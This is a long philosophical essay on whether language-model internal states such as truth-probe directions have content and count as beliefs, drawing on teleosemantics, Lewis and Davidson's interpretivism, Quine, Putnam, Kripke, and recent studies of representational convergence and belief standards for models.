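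New sentences, like copied ones, can inherit meaning in this way. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend this claim in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, as part of the view that models transmit human meaning much as printing presses do. They think the view has more trouble when a model makes up a name for something new, since no earlier speaker used the name for that thing. We could explain how the name refers if the model had beliefs and intentions, but then the model would be doing more than transmitting human meaning.

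Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that intentions are necessary for ordinary words too. In their example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else assumes she means the equipment, but most of us would say that her statement was false. So her intention, rather than the obvious interpretation, determined what "bat" meant.

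They then generalise from ambiguous words to all words. Any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages, so something has to determine which one a speaker is using. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which is meant. They argue that language models lack such intentions, so the models' outputs have no literal meaning, although readers can still learn truths from them.

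They accept that a speaker can sometimes defer to someone else. If Sita only overhears the remark about the bat, she can report it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. They think this is rare, but a model may defer in this way all the time. Its training connects it to English text rather than to a possible language with the same spelling, and that connection requires no intention. The argument about ambiguity is stronger than the general one. If nothing in the surrounding text or in the model favours either kind of bat, a model's sentence about a bat may well have no definite meaning, but that gives us no reason to say the same about "Warsaw is the capital of Poland".

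*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* takes the middle position that a model's outputs can be meaningful because of linguistic practice, even if the model fails the conditions for mental content. This is helpful for outputs, but the dispute settles little about a probe direction, because no community exchanges activation vectors as it does words or has a convention for using them.

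A defender of inherited use could argue that a vector may inherit its reference from the word "Italy" if the word produces the vector and the vector leads the model to print words about Italy. This is plausible for a vector that stands in for one word, but less so for the truth direction, which responds to sentences that don't contain the word "true". As the Baghdad example showed, a state that represents "widely asserted" could also make the model print "true", so a state doesn't automatically mean the same thing as the output it causes.

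The argument from intentions doesn't apply to internal states either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that expressions need intentions to connect them with a meaning, but an intention is itself a state with content. If it needed another intention to give it that content, the series would never end. *Teleosemantics* (2016), by David Papineau, similarly points out that if we explain what a sentence means by what speakers think, we then have to ask what gives their thoughts truth conditions. At least some internal states must therefore get their content in another way, and a model's states might do so even if the model intends nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise say that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind or understanding language.

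### Explaining the first representation

Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that, to explain how a physical system first comes to have representations, teleosemantics and several other theories rely on concepts that apply only to systems that already represent things. The clearest example is Dretske's learning period, during which a state that merely correlates with something is supposed to acquire the function of indicating it. Wu thinks the system must already have the right kind of organisation to use the state as an indicator, so the explanation keeps moving back the point at which representation begins.

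Wu is asking about a kind of representation that must meet three conditions: the state is about something, the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and the system can get things wrong by its own standards, not just by an observer's. Wu grants that the vectors in a neural network compress statistical patterns in data, and that this compression doesn't presuppose any earlier representation, but doubts whether training produces anything more.

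The charge of circularity is weaker for networks than for animals, because we can describe the whole training process without using the word "represent". The weights start random. By chance, some direction correlates slightly with a property of the input, and later layers respond to that direction. Where the response lowers the loss, training strengthens both the correlation and the response. After many steps, the network has a reliable signal and a mechanism that depends on it. A teleosemanticist can then say that the signal represents the property without having assumed that anything represented it at the start.

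Wu could accept every step and still deny that the result is a representation, since the network may respond only to a vector's position among other vectors and not to what the vector is about. The dispute would then be about whether an exploited correlation with the right history is enough for representation, not about circularity. According to teleosemantic theories it is enough, and anyone who disagrees has to explain what else is needed.

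One possible answer is Wu's requirement that a system be able to be wrong by its own standards, which many networks would have trouble meeting. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a model with frozen weights and no access to news could not discover that it was now wrong about the capital. Reynolds regards the ability to detect and repair new errors as separate from having content, which seems the better view. A ship's log can be wrong about yesterday's position even if nobody will ever correct it, so a theory that required correction would exclude too much.

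### How far each theory privileges a reading

All four kinds of theory treat content as relational, and none of them makes it a researcher's choice. They differ in how many interpretations they rule out, and they don't all support the same one.

| Theory | "True" | "False", sign reversed | "Widely asserted" | "Would be labelled true by the annotators" | How far it privileges a reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
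| **Information and causes** | Fits well, but "true or widely asserted" fits better | Carries the same information as "true" | Fits about as well as "true", and Fodor's test favours it for text-only training | May correlate with the score, but the annotators' verdicts don't cause it | Weakly: excludes unrelated properties but has trouble with close correlates |
| **Function** | Favoured if rewards for correct answers shaped the direction | Describes the same job with the labels exchanged | Favoured if only next-token prediction shaped it, unless the direction tracks truth as a step towards prediction | Excluded for the probe's annotators, but the beliefs of reviewers in training are a serious rival | Strongly if the training history is clear, though several descriptions of the function may remain |
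| **Exploited structure** | Favoured if scores combine as truths do and the network relies on this | Fits equally well if "and" and "or" change places | Fails where majority opinion breaks the rules of logic | Fits if the annotators' verdicts are consistent | Moderately: depends on relations among many states and on tests that nobody has completed |
| **Inherited use** | Fixes the meaning of the printed word "true" | Excluded for the printed word | Not what the printed word means | Not what the printed word means | Strongly for words, but doubtfully for a direction that stands for no particular word |

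## If content depends on interpretation, is it arbitrary?

The theories of content discussed so far take one state and look for the relation that gives it its content, whereas interpretivism starts from the whole system. On this view, a state has a certain content if the best overall interpretation of the system assigns it that content. Most interpretivists think that the standards for a good interpretation are strict and don't depend on anyone's preferences, so interpreters aren't free to assign whatever content they like.

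### What must an interpretation fit?

Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed the modern version of this view in the 1970s. They asked how someone could work out another person's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch, a task Davidson called "radical interpretation". Davidson's interpreter has only facts about behaviour, including which sentences the person accepts in which circumstances. The interpreter must also be charitable, which means interpreting the person as mostly rational and right.

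Lewis imagined a man called Karl and gave the interpreter every physical fact about him, including facts about his brain. Such internal facts matter when two networks give the same output for every input, but one calculates its answers and the other looks them up in an enormous table. Davidson's interpreter has to treat the two networks alike, whereas Lewis's could attribute different beliefs to them.

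Daniel Dennett also started from behaviour, but he compared beliefs to patterns. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 bits to record one pixel at a time. If it shows regular stripes with 100 stray pixels, we can record a short rule and the position of each stray pixel. Each position takes 14 bits, so the total is about 1,400 bits plus the rule. Someone has to notice the stripes to use this shorter description, but the description is possible whether or not anyone does. Dennett thought beliefs are real in this sense, because attributing them lets us predict behaviour with far less work. He accepted that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same behaviour, with no further fact to show which had found the real beliefs.

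| | Facts the interpretation must fit | What makes an interpretation good |
|---|---|---|
| **Davidson** | Behaviour and its circumstances | It makes the subject mostly rational and right |
| **Lewis** | All physical facts | It fits, is simple, and assigns natural contents |
| **Dennett** | Behaviour | It predicts well for little effort |
| **Chalmers** | Computational facts and relevant facts about the environment | It follows from a theory of content that nobody has yet completed |

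A theory can make meaning depend on interpretation without making it depend on an interpreter. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, points out that on Lewis's view, meaning depends on which interpretation is best, not on anyone's judgment that it is. (This is J. Robert G. Williams, not the Williams who wrote about structural correspondences.) Some followers of Davidson do give judgment a role. They compare meaning to colour, which many philosophers think depends partly on how things look to suitable observers.

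### A log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers adapts Lewis's project to AI. The starting facts are a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with whatever matters in its environment. The goal is a "thought log", a running list of the system's beliefs, goals and similar attitudes. His example is a chess program whose log reads roughly as follows:

- Goal: to win this game
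- Judgment, with credence (degree of belief) 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win
- Goal: to move the queen to f8
- Action: moves the queen to f8

A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at a given moment, or searching for those that meet some criterion. A more ambitious log would also record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

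Existing methods are a long way from this. In one kind of experiment, researchers edit a middle layer so that a model says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edited model also advises people to fly to Rome to see it. But given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". An interpreter could log that the model believes the tower is in Rome, that it has conflicting beliefs, or that it has only learned what to say after the tower's name. Chalmers takes the result as a sign that the method hasn't found a robust representation of the fact.

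### Quine's rabbit

The main threat to interpretivism is that several interpretations might be equally good. In 1960, W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since whenever one of these is present, so are the others. To choose between these readings, the linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but would first have to decide which of the speakers' words means "same". Quine thought that we could keep any of the three readings by adjusting how we translate other words, and that no fact made one of them the correct one.

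Gareth Evans replied that we should look at how words combine. Suppose the speakers also have a word that seems to mean "white", and they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" meant a part of a rabbit, they should be willing to call the foot a white gavagai. If they refuse, a defender of the "part" reading can say that the other word means "part of a white animal". This keeps the reading but makes the translation more complicated, so we need to know whether complexity counts against an interpretation. The same question arises when we interpret a network direction that responds to text about rabbits.

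### Putnam's permutation

Hilary Putnam made the problem precise. Suppose a language has three city names and two predicates, "is in Europe" and "is north of". We can assign every name to the wrong city and then reinterpret the predicates so that every sentence keeps its truth value.

| Expression | Ordinary reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | Baghdad |
| "Baghdad" | Baghdad | Lima |
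| "Lima" | Lima | Paris |
| "is in Europe" | Applies to Paris | Applies to Baghdad |
| "is north of" | Paris to Baghdad, Paris to Lima, Baghdad to Lima | Baghdad to Lima, Baghdad to Paris, Lima to Paris |

On the rival reading, "Paris is in Europe" is true because "Paris" refers to Baghdad and "is in Europe" applies to Baghdad. "Lima is north of Paris" is still false, because "Lima" refers to Paris and "is north of" doesn't apply to Paris and Baghdad in that order. Every other sentence keeps its truth value too. Three names can be matched with three cities in six ways, so the ordinary reading has five rivals.

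In general, let φ be any rule that exchanges objects for one another, and φ⁻¹ the rule that undoes it. A name for a now refers to φ(a), and a predicate now applies to x exactly when the original predicate applied to φ⁻¹(x). The reinterpreted sentence is therefore true exactly when the original predicate applied to φ⁻¹(φ(a)), which is a, so its truth value doesn't change.

If an interpretation only has to get the truth or falsity of whole sentences right, there is no fact about which city "Paris" refers to. *The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams, 2005) treats such puzzles as problems for particular theories of meaning, not for all of them. A causal theory can reject the permuted reading because the use of "Paris" traces back causally to Paris. The permutation argument also doesn't affect our four readings of the probe direction. Every permutation keeps the true sentences true, so it changes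 what a sentence is about without changing whether a high score goes with truth.

Causal theories also leave room for rival interpretations. Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, imagines a planet where every black object has a red object sealed inside it and every white object has a green one, with the inner and outer colours causally linked. When a creature there looks at a black object, its brain state tracks the black surface by one relation and the hidden red by a slightly different one. It is hard to see what physical fact would make one of these relations, rather than the other, count as representation. Pautz thinks conscious experience could not coherently be indeterminate in this way, but his argument leaves open whether thought and language could be. A similar question arises for a network trained on text, whose states might represent either that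 a claim is true or that it is widely asserted, although these two properties are less tightly linked than the colours.

### Plus and quus in a network

In Saul Kripke's example about rules, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where x quus y is the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both rules. She could reply that she was always disposed to answer 125. But people are also disposed to make mistakes, so we can't tell from how she would answer which answer is correct given what she meant.

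Suppose we train a network on every sum of two numbers below 100 and then give it 120 plus 30. If it outputs 150, it isn't computing a version of quus that departs from addition at 100, though it might still be computing one that departs from addition beyond the longest number it can take as input. If it outputs 50, that is a mistake only if the network was supposed to be adding. We could say that it adds but makes mistakes with large numbers, or that it correctly computes another function that drops the hundreds.

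Looking inside the network can help. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained to add on a "clock" with 113 hours, where counting starts again at 0 after 112. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Early in training it gave correct answers for those pairs and mostly wrong answers for the rest, as if it followed a rule that changed outside the training set. Later it was almost perfect on all pairs. The finished network turned each number into waves and combined them with identities such as

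cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

where w is the frequency of a wave. This calculation doesn't depend on whether a pair was in the training set, so the mechanism favours addition over the rival rule. There are also no larger numbers on which a hidden exception could appear.

But another kind of rival interpretation remains. On a five-hour clock, we can read each token as its usual number or as double that number.

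| Token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Doubled reading | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

On a five-hour clock, a network given the tokens 1 and 3 outputs 4. If each token stands for double its number, the network has been given 2 and 1 and has output 3, which is also correct. This works for every pair because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). On the 113-hour clock, we can multiply by anything from 1 to 112, which gives 112 readings on which the network adds every pair correctly. Nothing inside the network distinguishes these readings. To choose between them, we have to look at how people use the tokens outside the network, as with the sensors on the doors.

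### Rival logs for the same system

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, uses this tradition against Chalmers. It argues that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may meet every standard for a good interpretation. If so, there may be no unique sequence of thoughts to record, and the log will depend on choices someone made before starting it. It concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or justify standards strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

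A rival log for the chess program could contain a desire to lose and a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will lose. The move makes equally good sense on either log. Davidson's principle of charity counts against the rival log, which gives the program false beliefs about chess. Lewis's interpreter could also examine the mechanism and find that the program assigns high values to moves because similar moves led to wins in training.

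Credences are harder to determine. In the next table, an agent decides whether to take an umbrella. The expected value of each choice is the sum of its values in the different kinds of weather, each multiplied by the agent's credence in that weather.

| | First log | Rival log |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that it will rain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Value of taking the umbrella (rain, dry) | 6, 3 | 12, 2 |
| Value of leaving it (rain, dry) | 0, 6 | 0, 4 |
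| Expected value of taking it | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected value of leaving it | 3 | 3 |

The rival halves the credence in rain and doubles every value in the rain, then raises the credence in dry weather and lowers the values there to match. The two logs therefore give the same expected values for any action we add, so we could not learn from the agent's choices whether its credence in rain is 0.5 or 0.25. Decision theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world, but that assumption itself restricts which interpretations are allowed.

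The abstract's argument works well against a log based only on behaviour, but less well against Chalmers, who starts from computational facts and is open to theories that combine the information a state carries with how the system uses it. If the agent's network calculates 0.5 and uses that number both to answer questions about rain and to weigh its options, the first log has support that the rival lacks. Chalmers grants, though, that theories based on use often leave indeterminacies. Where ties remain, a log could include only what all the best interpretations have in common, such as that the agent prefers to take the umbrella. This would make the log shorter, but its contents wouldn't depend on who compiled it.

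### Are some meanings better candidates than others?

Lewis thought that most of these rivals fail for a simple reason, which is that they assign strange meanings. Green things resemble one another. Things that are "grue", meaning green before a certain date and blue afterwards, do not. Lewis called properties like green more "natural" and thought that an interpretation is better if it assigns natural properties to words and thoughts. Williams reconstructs the argument from Lewis's views about scientific theories:

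1. The correct interpretation is the best one, and fitting the data is only one of the things that make an interpretation good.
2. Simplicity is another.
3. To compare interpretations for simplicity, we must write them out in terms of perfectly natural properties, which Lewis expected physics to discover. The shorter one is simpler.

The last step prevents cheating. Otherwise we could invent a one-word name for a whole complicated theory and call the result simple.

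By this standard, the permuted reading of "is in Europe" does worse than the ordinary one, because the only description we have of it is longer: it describes being in Europe and then adds the exchange of cities. Plus is simpler than quus for the same reason. Williams accepts this as an effective reply to the usual permutation arguments but notes that it doesn't guarantee that the ordinary reading will be simpler. Some rival might have a short description that nobody has found, and some structures have symmetries that make a rival exactly as simple. The five-hour clock has such a symmetry, because the doubled reading leaves addition unchanged and so needs no new operation.

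Williams's main criticism uses a different kind of rival interpretation that doesn't start from the ordinary reading. A theorem proved by Leon Henkin implies that we can make any consistent set of sentences true by interpreting them as being about numbers. If the sentences say that Fido is a dog and Betsy is not, we can let "Fido" refer to 0, "Betsy" refer to 1 and "dog" apply only to 0. Suppose that everything a community finds too obvious to question could be true in a world with finitely many things. Then we can interpret all of it in terms of numbers with a finite list, whose length we'll call m.

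The length of the ordinary interpretation depends on physics, because on Lewis's view we have to define "dog" and "human" in terms of the most basic particles. Williams imagines worlds just like ours from quarks upwards, but in which quarks consist of smaller particles, those of still smaller ones, and so on. Each extra layer makes the definitions longer, while m stays the same. Eventually the ordinary interpretation is longer than m, and the numerical one beats it. People in such a world would behave exactly as we do, but their names for one another would not refer to people. Williams adds that we have no good reason to be confident that our world isn't like this.

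This criticism is aimed at one version of Lewis's view, on which the best interpretation is the one that makes our most obvious beliefs true. Williams leaves open whether a version based on linguistic conventions would avoid it. The argument also relies on the assumption that only the properties of fundamental physics are perfectly natural, which seems the best one to give up. Biologists make many generalisations about dogs without referring to particles, so being a dog may be natural enough without being defined in terms of them.

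### Natural for whom?

Once we count being a dog as a natural property, it is harder to say what makes a property natural apart from its usefulness to us. We may find green more natural than grue partly because of how our eyes work. Barry Taylor argued in 1993 that naturalness is relative to a theory, but Williams replies that naturalness would then not be objective enough for Lewis's purposes.

We could measure how natural a property is for a network by how easily the network can compute it. A property that takes one layer to extract would then be more natural than one that takes ten, even if English has no word for the first. This makes naturalness depend on the network but not on the interests of the researcher, who can be wrong about what the network computes easily.

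It is unclear whether this standard favors "true" or "widely asserted". Counting how often texts agree may be simple for a network trained to predict text, but a compact model of geography might predict thousands of sentences about cities more efficiently than a separate count for each. Lewis's own standard helps even less, because either property would need an enormously long definition in terms of particles.

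### Do separately trained networks agree?

If networks with different designs and training data group things in the same way, the groupings can't merely reflect a researcher's preference. This is one reason philosophers are interested in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Minyoung Huh and colleagues' proposal that models' representations become more alike as the models improve.

Their main measure checks whether two models place the same items close together. They take 1,024 images with captions, give the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists. Two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

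| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Unrelated models | 0.01 |
| Image and text models, 1,024 Wikipedia items | 0.135 |
| The same two models, 15 million items to choose neighbours from | 0.008 |
| Newer image and text models, cleaner captions | Above 0.3 |
| Two image models or two text models | About 0.5 |

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports the second and third scores. With only 1,024 items, an item may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because nothing closer is available. With millions, a vision model might match a car with one in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept their level of agreement, so the drop isn't just an effect of having more items. Agreement between image and text models also stayed stable when the researchers let the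 neighbourhood grow to 1% of the collection. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, traced the chance agreement among larger models to two causes. Vectors with more entries look more alike on many measures, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. The researchers therefore shuffled which caption went with which image, repeated the whole comparison many times, and found a threshold t that shuffled data rarely exceeded. If the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

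(s − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if s is below t. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125. On one measure of overall geometry, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is already a coarse test, so this "local" agreement is probably agreement about broad categories. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, similarly argue that the Platonic claim requires the strongest form of agreement, while shared neighbours are close to the weakest.

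*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores for cleaner captions and for models of the same type. With detailed captions written by people, separately trained image and text models agreed more than CLIP's two halves did, even though CLIP was trained to match images with text. Across 21 language models, agreement with a vision model correlated with scores on a general knowledge test at 0.66, and at 0.59 when the captions were cut to a tenth of their length. It did not correlate significantly with scores on mathematics problems. Better models therefore seem to agree more about what pictures show, but because this test also used 1,024 items, it doesn't answer the objection about fine detail.

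Other results suggest shared structure. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated vectors from one text model into those of another without any matched examples. But different attempts to read even a single network can find different features. Chalmers sees sparse autoencoders as a possible step towards a thought log, because they list the features active at each word. Also in 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained such autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting values. With about 131,000 features in each, only 30% appeared in both. Both lists could be accurate, as two maps can divide the same country into different regions, but a thought log based on either would depend partly on the random starting values.

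### Why agreement doesn't settle content

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) draws the strong conclusion from shared structure that meaning is not arbitrarily assigned but has the same form across languages, images and sounds. It rejects the Platonic explanation of this shared form as metaphysically implausible. The evidence does count against the idea that any assignment of contents is as good as any other. If two networks trained on different data both place "cat" near "dog" and far from "bridge", an interpreter who scrambles these words has to treat the agreement as a coincidence or invent equally scrambled relations to explain it.

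But even perfect agreement between two networks doesn't settle what their shared structure represents. Suppose two networks learn from different newspapers that both copied the same false report from a news agency. Both networks then place the false statement among the true ones. As with the aether, both may be misrepresenting what is true or correctly representing what is widely asserted. Adding a third network trained on a third newspaper wouldn't help. Adding images wouldn't fully remove the problem either, because people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the shared structure does in particular tasks, since measuring similarity in general can't show when a state is in error.

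A difference in structure doesn't prove a difference in content either. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies in which models behaved alike even though their internal representations didn't match. Similarly, Ernie and Johnny used different sets for the number 3 but could still count the same marbles.

### Egan's explanatory gloss

Frances Egan offers a way to accept that purposes matter without giving up objectivity. She separates the mathematical function a system computes from the "gloss" a theorist puts on it. An early stage of vision, for example, takes in light intensities and computes where they change sharply. In our surroundings, sharp changes usually occur at the edges of objects, so theorists say the mechanism represents edges. If a creature had the same mechanism but lived where such changes usually came from shadows, the mechanism would compute the same function, but theorists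 might say it represented shadows. The gloss connects the mathematics to what theorists want to explain, such as how an animal finds its way around.

For our probe direction, the fixed part would be the calculation that produces the activations and the way later layers use them. A researcher explaining how a chatbot answers geography questions correctly might say that the direction represents truth. Another researcher might say that it represents what people widely assert, to explain why the same chatbot repeats popular myths. On Egan's view, neither has to be mistaken if each gloss helps explain what it was meant to explain. But a gloss on which the direction represents the weather in Peru would explain neither behavior.

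This fits much of what researchers do, but it has an awkward consequence for lie detection. Whether a chatbot is lying seems to be a question about the chatbot. If the direction represents truth only relative to one explanatory purpose, then a probe can't show that the model "really" took its statement to be false. Egan's defenders could reply that the researcher should report the facts underlying the gloss, such as how the direction responds to myths and what changing it does. Those facts might be enough for a safety decision. But the mathematical description also depends on interpretation. In the clock example, we have to interpret the tokens before we can say which numbers the network adds.

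### Interpretation, purpose and free choice

Whether content is arbitrary depends on what determines it. We can test this by imagining two researchers who know all the same facts about a network but assign different contents to one of its states.

| What content depends on | If the two researchers disagree |
|---|---|
| The best interpretation (Lewis) | At least one is wrong, unless two interpretations tie |
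| The interpreter's purposes (Egan) | Both may be right if they are explaining different things, but either could be wrong about what explains it |
| Anyone's say-so | Neither can be wrong |

Only the last row makes content arbitrary. An argument for indeterminacy shows at most that some interpretations fit equally well, not that all of them do. On the five-hour clock, there are 120 ways to assign the five numbers to the five tokens, and only four make the network add correctly every time. Under the other 116, it gives wrong sums unless we replace addition with some contrived operation. We can choose among the four by convention or convenience, but anyone who claims that the network adds under one of the other 116 is mistaken.

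## What would make the state a belief?

Even if a high value along the probe direction for "The museum is closed today" represents that the museum is closed today, the network may not believe it. A person can take different attitudes toward the same content. She can believe that the museum is closed, suppose it for the sake of argument, hope for it, report it as someone else's opinion, or say it as a line in a play.

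### One content, several attitudes

Philosophers often distinguish belief from desire by asking what should change when the content doesn't match the world. If the museum turns out to be open, someone who believed it was closed should give up that belief, but someone who wanted it closed can go on wanting that. Belief-like states are sometimes called "thetic" and desire-like states "telic". Yetman gives conditions only for thetic states and takes no position on whether the states that meet them are beliefs.

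In a network, the attitudes would differ in what later layers do with the content.

| Attitude | What the network would do with "the museum is closed" |
|---|---|
| Belief | Rely on it in answers and plans, whatever the task |
| Supposition | Draw conclusions from it until the supposition ends |
| Desire | Choose outputs that would get the museum closed |
| Attribution | Use it to predict what a certain speaker will say, but not to answer for itself |
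| Role | Assert it in character, but not rely on it elsewhere |

A probe trained on plain statements has not been trained to distinguish sentences the network believes from sentences it only represents as true within a story. A high score for a sentence in a story may therefore indicate either.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before we treat it as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on it. We can learn which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting them choose between a dollar if one happens and a dollar if the other does, but a language model can't receive the dollar and might not care about it (*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*).

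Accuracy requires mostly correct scores on statements the network has had a good chance to learn. A researcher would test a truth probe on settled facts that are common in the training text. She could add statements that nobody can know, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", and check that the probe doesn't give them extreme scores.

Coherence requires the scores to be consistent with each other. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get about the same score, and a probe that works on two statements should also work when "and" joins them.

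Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects. A researcher could check this by training a probe on statements about cities and testing it on statements about plants. If the direction were the same but high values meant "true" for cities and "false" for plants, the representation would not be uniform, because she would need a different rule for each subject.

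To meet the use standard, the network must use the representation as it would use a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's invented example, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. A researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the representation. Such tests are harder for beliefs than for grammar, because a belief's effect depends on what else the system is doing. For example, true beliefs help an honest model inform people, but they also help a dishonest one deceive them.

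### Coherence in numbers

Suppose a truth probe gives "The museum is closed today" a score of 0.8 and its negation a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1.3, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. Someone who bet according to these scores would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the museum is closed, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it isn't. She would spend $1.30 and get back $1 either way.

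The fault might lie in the probe rather than the network. In a linear probe, lowering the constant b by 0.69 halves the odds that the probe gives to every sentence. The odds for p fall from 4:1 to 2:1, a probability of 0.67, and the odds for "not p" fall from 1:1 to 1:2, a probability of 0.33. The two probabilities now add up to 1. But the same change moves the probabilities for a second pair of statements further from adding up to 1.

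| | Statement | Negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, original b | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| First pair, lower b | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Second pair, original b | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Second pair, lower b | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The second pair needs a higher b, so no single value fixes both. If one value of b removed all the incoherence, the problem would be how the researcher set the probe, but when different pairs need opposite corrections, the problem is how the activations are arranged along w. The researcher should also check whether another direction does better before she calls the network incoherent.

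### What is measured and what someone decides

Each standard combines something a researcher can measure with something she has to decide.

| Standard | Fact about the network | Decision that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well the scores match the truth on a given set of statements | Which statements the network should know, and how many errors to allow |
| Coherence | How far the scores depart from the rules of probability | How large a departure to allow |
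| Uniformity | Whether one method of reading works on several subjects | Which subjects to include, and how complicated the method may be |
| Use | How outputs change when the representation changes | Which changes are appropriate for a belief |

Herrmann and Levinstein say they chose the standards partly for their usefulness to us. They call uniformity a "pragmatic" requirement, because a representation that varied unpredictably from sentence to sentence would not help an interpreter. They also accept that better tools could reveal uniformity in a network that seems to lack it now. This suggests that uniformity mainly makes beliefs easier to measure. A person whose brain stored beliefs about plants and beliefs about tools in quite different ways would still have both kinds of belief.

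Herrmann and Levinstein also chose their accuracy standard partly for convenience. They considered asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence, but preferred accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why a model succeeds. The choice matters for the network trained only on books from Darwin's time, whose high score for the sentence about the aether would be reasonable but inaccurate. They grant that reasonableness might be the better standard for models trained on specially selected text.

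The need for a threshold doesn't make the ascription arbitrary. No fact about human height determines where "tall" begins, but a woman of 190 cm is still taller than a woman of 160 cm. Similarly, a network that does better on all four standards is closer to having beliefs than one that does worse on all four. If one network is more coherent and another makes more use of its representation, we can't rank them until we decide how much each standard counts.

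### Active and stored beliefs

Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers calls beliefs that persist in this way dispositional and contrasts them with occurrent judgments, which are active at a particular time. In a network, the weights would encode dispositional beliefs and the activations would encode occurrent judgments. A truth probe reads activations, so at best it measures a judgment that the network makes while processing a sentence, possibly for the first time.

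Stored beliefs raise a further problem for Chalmers's thought log. A critic can object that if believing p includes believing "p or q", the log would hide a real difference between networks. Let p be "Lima is in Peru" and q be "Lima is in Chile". One network stores p and works out "p or q" when someone asks. Another also stores "p or q" as a separate entry and looks it up. The log would list the same beliefs for both. But if engineers edit the entry for p so that it places Lima in Brazil, the first network should start to reject "p or q", while the second may still accept it.

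We could count a belief as stored only if the network can produce it within a certain number of steps, but someone would have to choose the number. A better reply is that Chalmers's more ambitious log would show the difference because it also records mechanisms. The critic is right that the list of beliefs alone would not predict the edit's effect.

Some evidence also counts against crediting a network with every consequence of what it has stored. Poulis and colleagues tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Probes trained on simple statements about where cities are did much worse on these, although the sentences require only the same facts and some counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, where 0.5 is chance, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The network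 therefore had some information about whether the longer sentences were true, but didn't encode it along the direction that worked for the shorter ones.

### Attitudes that require no mind

Some sceptics hold that belief requires consciousness, understanding or a mind, and that AI systems have none of these. Chalmers replies by proposing "generalized propositional attitudes" rather than insisting on the word "belief". These attitudes play a similar part in explaining and predicting behaviour, and he stipulates that a system can have them without a mind. He thinks several notions are close to our ordinary notion of belief, and that disputes about which is really belief are at least partly verbal.

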